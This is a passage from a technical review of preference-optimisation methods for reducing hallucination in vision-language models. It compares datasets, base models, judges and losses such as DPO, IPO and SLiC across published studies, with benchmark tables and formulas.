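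The paper also reports that scores moved further from the baseline as datasets grew, which is true of POVID and RLHF-V but not of VLFeedback. RLHF-V's score fell another 2.6 points when the dataset grew by only about 700 examples. This drop is hard to explain by dataset size and may reflect chance or different training settings.

The gain on LLaVA 1.5 is less certain than the loss on LLaVA 1.6. Wadhawan and colleagues retested the released POVID checkpoint and obtained 31.8 on MM-Vet, the same score its developers had reported. This is 0.9 points above the 30.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but even the 2.0-point gain from Wadhawan and colleagues' own method on the same model was not statistically significant. Among the other checkpoints they list under LLaVA-1.5-7B, SIMA scored slightly higher than the base model, HA-DPO equalled it, and RLAIF-V and CSR scored slightly lower. The reversal is fairly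 described as a small, doubtful gain on LLaVA 1.5 and, for two of the three datasets, a clear loss on LLaVA 1.6.

A high baseline does not make a drop in score inevitable. Wadhawan and colleagues' preference data raised Qwen2-VL-7B from 62.1 to 65.4 on MM-Vet, although the gain was not significant. Amirloo and colleagues obtained 43.99 with LLaVA 1.6 and the full POVID dataset when they replaced DPO with IPO, a related loss function. The drop to 40.60 with DPO therefore depends on the algorithm as well as on the base model and the data.

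Several other things differed between the two studies:

- POVID's developers did not equalise the sizes of the datasets they compared.
- Amirloo and colleagues used the enlarged RLHF-V dataset, which may not be the version that POVID's developers had.
- They searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and values of $\beta$, and reported the best result for each method.
- They ran the benchmarks with their own version of a public test program, and MM-Vet relies on GPT-4 as a grader, whose behaviour changes between releases.

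Poor tuning is an unlikely cause of the drop, because the tuning search should have favoured the datasets unless Amirloo and colleagues chose the best settings using other benchmarks. The reversal is good evidence that the finding on LLaVA 1.5 did not carry over to a new setting, but weaker evidence that the base model alone was responsible.

### Why POVID's image distortion did not transfer

POVID distorts the image to produce the extra rejected answer, $\tilde{y}^-$, one token at a time. The model predicts each next token of the chosen answer from the noisy image, and its wrong guesses replace the original tokens. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* reports that this step improved LLaVA 1.5 on every benchmark in its ablation.

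Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 POVID pairs, with and without image distortion. Adding distortion lowered the MMHal-Bench-V score from 2.93 to 2.64, below the 2.75 of the model without preference training. It also lowered MM-Vet from 43.39 to 41.28, LLaVA-Bench from 81.89 to 80.15, and object recall from 71.80 to 69.39. Of the eight measures reported, only POPE rose, by 0.15 points.

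One proposed explanation is that guessing one token at a time produces nonsense. For example, the model may corrupt half of a two-word noun and leave the other half intact. Such an answer is already improbable, so learning to avoid it teaches the model little. This is plausible, but POVID generated answers for LLaVA 1.5 in the same way, so it doesn't explain why training against them helped that model.

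The amount of noise may matter more. POVID adds noise to the image in 500 steps by default, and Amirloo and colleagues found it hard to choose one amount that suits every image. They also note that LLaVA 1.6's image encoding creates a lot of redundancy among the image tokens. An amount of noise that obscures the right details for LLaVA 1.5 might therefore obscure too little or too much for LLaVA 1.6, but neither study varied the noise on both models.

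The loss function may have differed as well. With $h$ as defined for DPO, POVID's published loss, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reproduces, puts both rejected answers inside one logistic function:

$$
-\log \sigma\big(\alpha\, h(y^+) - \beta_1\, h(y^-) - \beta_2\, h(\tilde{y}^-)\big)
$$

Here $h(\tilde{y}^-)$ uses the noisy image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. POVID's released code instead averages two separate DPO losses, one for each rejected answer, and Amirloo and colleagues followed the code. In the published form, once the model has made GPT-4V's error very unlikely, the whole expression is close to zero and the noisy-image answer has little further influence on training, whereas averaging the losses preserves each rejected answer's influence. But if POVID's developers used the released code for their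 own results, both studies used the same loss.

### One dataset on six base models

Wadhawan and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. They built a dataset called VaPR from 30,000 examples in LLaVA 1.5's supervised training data. The chosen answer is the original one, sometimes reworded. GPT-4o made the rejected answer by inserting an error into the chosen one, such as six aeroplanes in place of four, while keeping the length and style similar. The researchers ran DPO on six base models with the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and $\beta$. Only the warm-up period differed between the LLaVA and Qwen models.

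The averages below, in points, are calculated from the paper's scores on ten benchmarks, and the percentages are those the paper reports. The seven-benchmark column leaves out LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and ConTextual (questions about images that contain text), in which GPT-4 grades open-ended answers.

| Base model | Mean score before | DPO gain (points) | DPO gain as reported (%) | DPO gain on seven benchmarks (points) | Change from SFT (points) |
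|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 2.3 | 7 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 2.1 | 6 | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.8 | 2.0 | 5 | 1.0 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | −8.3 |

Weaker models gain more on average, but the percentages overstate how much more because they are relative to each model's starting score. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rise from 16.8 to 20.6 on ConTextual counts as 23 per cent. LLaVA-1.5-7B gains about seven times as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B in percentages, but about four times as much in points.

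Most of the remaining difference in gains between models comes from the three open-ended benchmarks. On LLaVA-Bench, the 7B LLaVA gains 11.4 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which starts above 100, gains 0.1. On the other seven benchmarks, every model gains between 0.5 and 1.3 points, and the weakest model has the third-largest gain. Weak models therefore appear to benefit more from alignment partly because stronger models have little room to improve on some benchmarks.

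The strength of the base model also doesn't predict which Qwen model gains more. Qwen2-VL-7B starts slightly above Qwen2.5-VL-3B and gains more than twice as much over the ten benchmarks. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains of the Qwen models to their strong earlier training. Qwen2.5-VL's round of preference optimization could also explain why it gains less than Qwen2-VL, if Qwen2-VL had none. But the difference between the two disappears on the seven benchmarks, so it is weak evidence.

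The last column gives the results when Wadhawan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on VaPR with SFT instead of DPO. Every model got worse, so the gains from DPO did not come simply from further training on well-chosen examples. The researchers conclude that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers produced the gains, and the results on all six models support this.

The loss from SFT on the same dataset also varied by base model, from about one point for the LLaVA models to between five and eight for the Qwen models. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that models with strong earlier training overfit to such a small dataset. Another possible explanation is the origin of the answers. LLaVA 1.5 had already learned from these examples, so repeating them changed little, whereas SFT pulled the Qwen models towards the answers of an older and weaker system. The fall in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's LLaVA-Bench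 score from 101.4 to 80.2 would fit this explanation.

The measured gain also depends on the amount of data. The LLaVA models already improved substantially with 3,000 pairs, while the Qwen models improved modestly and benefited more from the larger sets. A researcher who used only 3,000 pairs could conclude that the method hardly works on newer models.

### Old and new base models in 2026

Two 2026 papers, one on UE-DPO by Zhang, Mao and colleagues and one on OPPO by Zou and colleagues, each apply a method to LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and they disagree about how much the newer model can gain. The first, *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced UE-DPO, which gives extra weight to words in the chosen answer that the model seems to guess from language habits instead of reading from the image. UE-DPO also reduces the penalty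 on some image-dependent words in the rejected answer. Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained on RLHF-V's 5,700 examples and also ran plain DPO on the same data.

The table gives the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination, in per cent:

| Study | Base model | Before | Plain DPO | Study's own method | Share of baseline rate removed by own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (OPPO) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.4 | 34.5 | 14.9 | 63% |
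| Zou and colleagues (OPPO) | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 47% |
| Zou and colleagues (OPPO) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.1 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues (UE-DPO) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues (UE-DPO) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.4 | 22.6 | 14.7 | 67% |

In Zou and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL starts with about half of LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate, so a smaller gain in percentage points is unsurprising. But OPPO also removes a much smaller share of Qwen's errors. The lower starting rate can't explain that by itself, unless Qwen's errors are harder to remove. Earlier preference training is one possible reason they might be harder to remove.

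Zhang and colleagues report the opposite pattern. Plain DPO nearly halves the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and lowers LLaVA-1.5-7B's by about a third. A newer base model evidently doesn't always have less to fix, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B starts with a higher rate than LLaVA-1.5-7B on this test. If Qwen's earlier preference training covered the 3B model, a second round could still reduce hallucination substantially.

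The two Qwen models differ in size, and the papers use different data and very different training settings. Zhang and colleagues used a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with $\beta = 0.1$, while Zou and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with $\beta = 0.5$ for OPPO. A higher learning rate and a lower $\beta$ both let a model move further from its reference, so Qwen2.5-VL's small gains under OPPO may come partly from Zou and colleagues' choice of settings.

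The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. On MMHal-Bench, plain DPO in Zhang and colleagues' study barely changes LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate, which falls from 61 to 60 per cent, and makes Qwen2.5-VL-3B slightly worse, raising its rate from 49 to 52 per cent. UE-DPO lowers the rates to 48 and 41 per cent respectively.

The advantage of UE-DPO over plain DPO varies less between base models than either method's total gain. On AMBER it is 5.5 points for LLaVA and 7.9 for Qwen, and on MMHal-Bench it is 12 and 11. This comparison also doesn't rely on the untrained LLaVA score, which Zhang and colleagues appear to have taken from Yang and colleagues' tests. However, Zhang and colleagues set the strength of the extra weighting separately for each base model, at 0.3 for the 7B LLaVA and 0.15 for Qwen, so the method was not exactly the same for both.

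### LLaVA-1.5 as a common yardstick

Few people would now choose LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, for its abilities, but it remains useful because so many teams have aligned it. Zhang and colleagues could compare UE-DPO with seven earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B without retraining them, and no newer model offers as many published comparisons. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data are public, so researchers can check them for overlap with a preference dataset. Unlike many of its successors, it also had no earlier preference training that could confound the results.

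Results on a single base model can show that a training signal has an effect. VaPR raised scores on NaturalBench, which pairs similar images with questions whose answers differ between them, by a statistically significant amount on all six base models, so the LLaVA result alone would have correctly predicted the direction of the change for Qwen. Predicting from LLaVA would also have meant expecting large gains on LLaVA-Bench, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost a point there.

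Changing the base model can also change how competing methods rank. On AMBER, Zou and colleagues report a hallucination rate for mDPO that is 10 points lower than plain DPO's on LLaVA-1.5 but 0.3 points higher on Qwen2.5-VL. The 0.3-point gap is too small to establish that mDPO is worse, and mDPO's LLaVA-1.5 score may come from an earlier paper, but its large advantage does not appear on Qwen2.5-VL.

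LLaVA-1.5 is worth keeping as a link to earlier work, but it is not enough on its own. A paper that proposes a method for current models also needs results on at least one current base model, with plain DPO run on the same data for comparison. OPPO, for example, beats plain DPO on AMBER by 19.6 points on LLaVA-1.5 but by only 1.3 on Qwen2.5-VL.

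## How preference data changes the result when model and algorithm are fixed

If researchers keep the base model and the algorithm fixed, the preference data should account for what remains of a difference in scores. But a preference dataset has several parts, and two published datasets usually differ in all of them. The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues divides such data into sources, model responses and annotations. A finer division shows how little three well-known datasets have in common:

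| Part | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80,000 prompts, four answers each | 17,000 pairs | 5,700 pairs |
| Prompts and images | Nine datasets | LLaVA's instruction data | At first one instruction dataset, later several |
| Chosen answer | A highly rated answer from a pool of 12 models | The existing training answer | A model's answer after human correction |
| Rejected answer | A lower-rated answer from the pool | The chosen answer with errors added | The same answer before correction |
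| Source of judgement | GPT-4V's ratings | GPT-4V, which wrote the errors | Human annotators |

Amirloo and colleagues also distinguish ranked datasets from constructed ones. In a ranked dataset, such as VLFeedback, a judge ranks existing answers. In a constructed dataset, a person or model edits an answer to make it better or worse, so the order is known in advance.

### Three datasets cut to the same size

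The MM-Vet reversal came from Amirloo and colleagues' runs on LLaVA 1.6-7B with each dataset at full size and cut to 5,000 random examples. The same runs show how much dataset size matters on other benchmarks, where higher is again better:

| Preference data | Examples | POPE | MMHal-Bench | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.40 | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
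| VLFeedback | 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 66.67 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.16 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 73.48 |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.15 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 64.26 |
| VLFeedback | 5,000 | 86.31 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 68.03 |
| POVID | 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| RLHF-V | 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.25 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 64.68 |

Reducing the size of VLFeedback lowers the trained model's LLaVA-Bench score from 90.55 to 83.10. The full dataset raised the score by 9.7 points and the reduced one by 2.3, so about three quarters of the gain depended on size. A paper comparing full VLFeedback with full POVID on this benchmark could easily have attributed the advantage to GPT-4V's ratings or the variety of the answers, when it came mostly from having more examples.

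On the original MMHal-Bench, POVID at full size has the highest score, 3.16, which agrees with what its developers found on LLaVA 1.5, though RLHF-V trails by only 0.01. This lead also disappears when each dataset has 5,000 examples. POVID then scores 2.93, level with VLFeedback and well below RLHF-V's 3.25.

More data does not always improve results. Training on the full VLFeedback dataset lowers the model's POPE score by 4.6 points, while training on the reduced one barely lowers it. Large differences between datasets remain at 5,000 examples, so size does not explain everything. At that size, POVID leads on POPE, RLHF-V on MMHal-Bench-V and VLFeedback on LLaVA-Bench, so which dataset looks best depends on the benchmark. RLHF-V may reduce hallucination partly by making the model say less, since the training that gives it the best MMHal-Bench-V score also lowers its LLaVA-Bench score by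 almost nine points and makes it name fewer of the objects in a picture.

In this experiment, a larger dataset also means more training. At the same batch size and number of epochs (passes through the data), 80,000 examples produce sixteen times as many updates as 5,000. Amirloo and colleagues tried three, five and seven epochs, which is too narrow a range to make up the difference. The experiment therefore can't show whether VLFeedback's extra examples helped because they were new or because the model trained for longer. Training on the 5,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset produces would help distinguish these explanations.

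The paper reports no repeated training runs, but two of its tables give different LLaVA-Bench scores, 80.85 and 78.96, for LLaVA 1.6-7B without preference training. Scores on this benchmark can evidently differ by about two points with no change to the data. VLFeedback's fall of 7.5 points is much larger than that, but the remaining gain of 2.3 points over the baseline is only slightly larger.

### Changing the parts of VLFeedback in turn

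Comparing datasets of equal size leaves the effects of four parts of the data mixed together. Amirloo and colleagues separated some of these effects by building new 5,000-example datasets from VLFeedback, whose many prompts and answers let them select particular kinds of examples.

First, GPT-4 wrote new rejected answers. Given a prompt and its chosen answer, it inserted a realistic error, such as a wrong object, count, colour or position. In one example it was given to imitate, a driving assistant recommends driving on because the traffic light is green, and the corrupted version recommends stopping because the light is red. Nobody could tell which is right without the image. This matters because DPO only requires the model to separate the two answers. If the wording alone reveals the false one, the model can lower its loss without using the image. In side experiments, results were worse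 when a less capable model inserted the errors or when the errors were openly labelled.

They then switched from varied to familiar prompts. Finally, they kept the familiar prompts and took the chosen answers only from GPT-4V or only from LLaVA 1.5-7B, which is weaker than the model being trained.

| Prompts | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
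|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 12 models | Lower-rated answers | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 68.03 |
| Varied | 12 models | Corrupted copies | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 68.66 |
| Familiar | 12 models | Corrupted copies | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 70.44 |
| Familiar | GPT-4V | Corrupted copies | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 69.08 |
| Familiar | LLaVA 1.5-7B | Corrupted copies | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 70.13 |

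Using corrupted copies raises the MMHal-Bench-V score by 0.33 and the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.6 points, but also causes the drop on MM-Vet described earlier. Using familiar prompts then cancels the gain on MMHal-Bench-V. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the model had become wordier, which would fit its higher object recall.

GPT-4V, a much stronger teacher, does not seem to have brought a consistent benefit. The model trained on the weaker teacher's answers scored 1.9 points higher on LLaVA-Bench, but the untrained model's two scores differ by at least that much. The two trained models tied on MMHal-Bench-V, and the one trained on GPT-4V's answers scored higher on the original MMHal-Bench, 3.30 to 3.03.

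GPT-4V, a stronger model, still filtered LLaVA's answers, because the researchers used only those that GPT-4V had rated above the other models' answers. The prompts on which LLaVA's answer was rated best may also be easier than those on which GPT-4V's was, in which case the two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their teachers.

The DPO loss suggests another reason why the teacher mattered so little. It depends on $h(y^+) - h(y^-)$, and each $h$ is a sum over the tokens of an answer. If the chosen and rejected answers share their first $k$ tokens, those terms are identical and cancel:

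$$
h(y^+) - h(y^-) = \sum_{t>k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x, y^+_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t\mid x, y^+_{<t})} - \sum_{t>k} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x, y^-_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t\mid x, y^-_{<t})}
$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. After the first error, words that both answers share follow different text, so their contributions to the two sums are similar but no longer cancel exactly. A corrupted copy keeps most of the teacher's vocabulary and style, so the model learns from the pair about the inserted error and little about how the teacher writes. When a GPT-4V answer is paired with a lower-rated answer from another model, the two differ in vocabulary and style throughout, and the model can learn from that too.

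If this is right, the teacher's strength could matter a good deal with ranked pairs. Amirloo and colleagues describe the high LLaVA-Bench score from full VLFeedback as similar to distillation, in which a model learns by copying a better one. But their experiment can't test the idea, because it followed a single sequence of changes. They trained on only five of the twelve datasets possible with two kinds of prompt, three sources of chosen answers and two kinds of rejected answer. They compared the teachers only with familiar prompts and corrupted answers, not with ranked ones. They also changed the prompts only after introducing corruption, so the 0.37-point loss on MMHal-Bench-V may not occur with ranked answers.

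The small corrupted datasets still show that dataset size can matter less than expected. The model trained on 5,000 pairs with LLaVA 1.5's answers scores within two points of the one trained on full VLFeedback on LLaVA-Bench, and 5.7 points higher on POPE. It also scores slightly higher on LLaVA-Bench than the 34B model of the same family without preference training (88.64 against 88.35). That result is hard to attribute to anything it learned about images from a weaker 7B teacher, so LLaVA-Bench scores probably reflect answering style as well as vision.

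### Letting the model write its own rejected answers

GPT-4 invents errors that sound plausible to GPT-4, and the model in training might never make them. Amirloo and colleagues therefore devised Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS), which gets the errors from the model itself by hiding most of the image. It needs only ordinary supervised training data, and works as follows:

1. Take an image, a prompt and the correct answer. The correct answer becomes the chosen one.
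2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each vector that represents the image, and hide the vector if its number falls below a threshold. At the threshold of 0.99 used for the main results, the model sees about one vector in a hundred.
3. Cut each sentence of the correct answer at a random point, keep the opening, and have the model complete the sentence. If the opening begins with "yes" or "no", swap that word half the time, because the rest of a short answer often follows from it.
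4. Compare the result with the correct answer, using a separate model that measures how close two texts are in meaning. If the similarity is 0.97 or more on a scale where 1 means identical, repeat with a new mask and new cuts. After four unsuccessful attempts, the model writes a complete answer without the correct openings.

In step 3, the new ending of sentence $k$ is a sample from

$$
\tilde{y}^-_{k,2} \sim \pi_\theta\big(\,\cdot \mid \tilde{x},\; y^+_{<k},\; y^+_{k,1}\big)
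$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the prompt with the mostly hidden image, $y^+_{<k}$ holds the correct versions of all earlier sentences and $y^+_{k,1}$ is the opening that the procedure keeps. An error in one sentence therefore can't lead the next one further astray, and the finished answer stays close to the chosen one.

One training image shows a street sign that reads "Telegraph Hill" and "Greenwich Road". With 99 per cent of the image hidden, the model lacked visual evidence and completed the sentence with common street names, "Broadway" and "Spring Street". When the researchers blurred the image with noise instead, the model responded that the picture was too blurry to read. Almost all the noise-based answers passed the similarity test in step 4 because saying that an image is blurry differs in meaning from any correct answer. Learning to reject such answers is not much use to a model that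 will see clear images.

Amirloo and colleagues tested several sources of rejected answers on the same 5,000 POVID images, prompts and chosen answers. This isolates the effect of the rejected answers much better than comparing whole datasets does.

| Source of rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 68.13 |
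| GPT-4V | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 71.80 |
| BDHS with a noisy image | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 75.16 |
| BDHS with a masked image | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 75.58 |
| BDHS with a masked image, new answers during training | 88.83 | 2.99 | 85.03 | 74.09 |
| GPT-4V and BDHS together, new answers during training | 88.38 | 2.81 | 84.01 | 74.00 |

Training on rejected answers that the model wrote with a masked image (BDHS) raises its LLaVA-Bench score by 5.5 points, against 1.0 for training on GPT-4V's errors. But the MMHal-Bench-V score doesn't change unless the model writes new rejected answers during training, and on the original MMHal-Bench the trained model scores lower than the untrained one (2.61 against 2.95). The source of the rejected answers clearly changes what the model learns, and BDHS seems to make answers fuller more reliably than it makes them truthful. Using both sources together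 gave no further improvement on these measures.

A further test removed step 3 and let the model write the whole rejected answer with the image masked. The LLaVA-Bench score barely changed, from 86.33 to 86.08, but the MMHal-Bench-V score fell from 2.71 to 2.51. Keeping the chosen and rejected answers close therefore seems to matter for hallucination but not for the gain on LLaVA-Bench.

The advantage over GPT-4V's errors did not hold on other data. When Amirloo and colleagues replaced GPT-4's corruption with BDHS on 5,000 VLFeedback examples, LLaVA-Bench fell from 88.64 to 86.68 and MMHal-Bench-V from 3.01 to 2.87. BDHS is a cheap substitute for an outside model, but these results don't show that a model's own errors make better rejected answers in general.

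*RemoteShield* (2026), which concerns VLMs for Earth observation, also obtains answers from degraded inputs. It compares candidate answers drawn from clean inputs alone, from perturbed inputs alone, and from both. It concludes that reliable preference pairs need both kinds of input and several sampled answers per input.

### Human corrections and stronger models as sources of answers

A corrupted copy matches the chosen answer in style because it is mostly the same text. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) aim for a similar match by sampling all the candidate answers from one model with the same prompt and settings, changing only the random seed. They call these answers "deconfounded". Amirloo and colleagues object that this kind of sampling doesn't necessarily produce pairs with minimal differences.

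To test the approach, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5-7B on the images and prompts of the RLHF-V dataset with three combinations of answers. Both hallucination rates in the table come from Object HalBench:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Responses with a hallucination (%) | Hallucinated objects (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 54.5 | 27.8 | 73.5 |
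| Human correction | The answer before correction | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5's own | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5's own | LLaVA 1.5's own | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 |

Replacing only the rejected answers lowers the first rate by 2.8 points, and then replacing the chosen answers lowers it by another 15.6. The researchers considered the human corrections more accurate, but the model learned less from them. They suspect the human text introduced superficial patterns that let the model tell chosen answers from rejected ones without attending to the facts. The human corrections also started from other models' answers, so they were further from what LLaVA 1.5 would write, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the superficial patterns.

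This result partly conflicts with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a study of language models which found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. In both studies, the chosen answers mattered most. The findings differ on what makes a chosen answer good, because in the RLAIF-V experiment the more accurate chosen answers did worse. Evidence from text models may not transfer to vision-language models, since a text pair has no image for the model to ignore.

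Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, varied the source of both answers in each preference pair. In their method, ViPSy, the model being trained describes an image eight times, and an image generator draws a new picture from each description. A judge model compares each picture with the original and lists the objects they share. The objects that recur become a "visual cue". The model then writes eight answers with the cue in its prompt, and the judge picks the best and worst supported answers as a pair. DPO trains the model on this pair using the original prompt without the cue.

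Keeping the cue and the rest of the method fixed, Nam and Jeong had stronger models write the eight answers for training LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Writer of both answers | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, objects (%) | AMBER hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.3 | 25.9 | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself | 4.0 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.6 | 10.4 | 18.5 |
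| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.6 | 16.6 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.6 | 15.1 | 24.3 |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, since the standard deviation over five runs of the standard method was 0.5 points for the first column and 1.5 for AMBER.

Amirloo and colleagues found weak and strong teachers about equal, whereas Nam and Jeong found strong teachers clearly worse. But the two experiments changed different things. Amirloo and colleagues varied only the chosen answers, made the rejected ones by corruption, and never used the model being trained as a teacher. Nam and Jeong replaced both answers, and their weak teacher was the model itself. They argue that preference data should stay close to the model's own output (on-policy), and the teacher's strength itself may have had no effect. A useful extra run would take answers from an outside model about as weak as LLaVA-1.5. If training on those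 answers also gave poor results, the cause would be their distance from the model being trained rather than the teacher's strength.

The cue contributes less than the choice of which model writes the answers. Without the cue, LLaVA-1.5's own answers lower the AMBER rate from 36.8 to 19.7 per cent, and adding the cue lowers it to 9.6. On Object HalBench the corresponding response rates are 51.3, 7.6 and 4.0 per cent. A reader who saw only the first and last figures could easily credit the image generator with an improvement that comes mostly from having the model write its own answers and a large judge choose between them.

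### Who judges, and how

The judge can change the result even when the answers come from the same source. In RLAIF-V, a language model splits each answer into single claims, and each claim becomes a yes/no question, such as whether a clock reads about 11:20. The judge, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, answers each question from the image. The original answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes".

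Yu and colleagues compared this procedure with a single overall grade from the same judge, with a smaller judge (OmniLMM-12B), and with VLFeedback's ratings from GPT-4V. The second column gives the share of pairs in which human evaluators agreed that the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one.

| Judgement | Human agreement (%) | Object HalBench, responses (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
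|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |
| One overall grade, same judge | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |
| Claim by claim, smaller judge | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| VLFeedback, rated by GPT-4V | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the method of evaluation. They show that poor evaluation can cancel nearly all the benefit of preference training. With overall grades, people judged a third of the pairs to be in the wrong order, and training on those grades left the model almost as prone to hallucination as LLaVA 1.5 without preference training, at 54.5 per cent.

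The VLFeedback row doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. Yu and colleagues used the same amount of data, but VLFeedback's answers come from a pool of other models. People agree with its preference pairs slightly more often than with the smaller judge's, yet training on it gives a higher hallucination rate. Something other than the judge's accuracy must explain this, most likely the answers or the prompts.

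Once the judge is good enough, replacing it seems to change little. Nam and Jeong's default judge was Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen3-VL-30B agreed with 98.4 per cent of its selections and GPT-5 mini with 95.8 per cent. The resulting models hallucinated in 9.6 to 9.8 per cent of AMBER descriptions, whichever judge made the selections. The judges' agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since they could all make the same mistakes, but these results rule out the choice among them as the source of ViPSy's gain.

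### Size and answer length as hidden differences

Changing one part of a dataset often changes its size too, as when a filter removes poor pairs. In *MINOS* (2025), researchers training a multimodal judge kept only DPO pairs with a wide enough gap between the scores of the two answers, which left a smaller dataset with a stronger training signal. Because the filter both improved the quality of the pairs and reduced their number, a fair test of quality needs a comparison with a random subset of the unfiltered pairs of the same size.

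The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them, because datasets of equal size can differ in how many of their pairs are hard enough to be useful. *DA-DPO* (2026) estimates how difficult each pair is and adjusts DPO accordingly to reduce overfitting. With 10,000 examples from VLFeedback or LLaVA-RLHF, it beat plain DPO on most benchmarks.

Answer length is harder to control and can produce a false gain by itself. Suppose that every object a model mentions has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that a description with $n$ objects contains at least one error is

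$$
1 - (1 - 0.05)^n
$$

which is 40 per cent for ten objects and 23 per cent for five. Preference data that taught the model to mention half as many objects would nearly halve the share of descriptions with a hallucination, although the model would be no better at recognising anything.

The experiments differ in how well they guard against this:

| Experiment | Number of training examples | Answer length |
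|---|---|---|
| Amirloo and colleagues, all runs at equal size | 5,000 | Not reported; object recall gives a rough indication |
| Yu and colleagues, human corrections | Same prompts; number of pairs not given | Average difference under one word in RLAIF-V's own pairs |
| Yu and colleagues, VLFeedback comparison | Equal | Average difference under one word in RLAIF-V's own pairs |
| Nam and Jeong, all ablations | One pair per image, so probably equal | Not reported in the ablations |

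RLAIF-V matches answer lengths by filtering out pairs whose chosen answer is too short. Yu and colleagues don't state in the main text whether the human-corrected pairs went through the same filter. If those corrections were longer than the rejected answers, the model could have learned to write longer answers and so made more mistakes.

The percentage of hallucinated objects is a partial check on whether shorter descriptions explain these reductions, because in the simple model above it stays at 5 per cent whatever the description's length. In the RLAIF-V experiment, replacing the human corrections with the model's own answers reduced that percentage by 60 per cent (from 11.8 to 4.7) and the share of responses with a hallucination by 61 per cent. In Nam and Jeong's experiment, replacing GPT-5 mini's answers with the model's own reduced both by more than 80 per cent. Shorter descriptions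 alone would have lowered mainly the share of responses with a hallucination. If models make most of their errors late in a description, however, stopping early would lower both measures.

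## How the training algorithm changes the result when model and data are fixed

In a fair test of an algorithm, every run starts from the same checkpoint, trains on the same preference pairs and differs only in the loss. Only offline methods can be compared this way, because online DPO and reinforcement learning also use new answers generated during training.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on the same pairs

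IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) are two other offline losses. All three can be written as functions of one quantity, the scaled gap $u = \beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]$ from the DPO loss. For a single pair they are

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1 + e^{-u}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = (u - 1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max(0,\, 1 - u)
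$$

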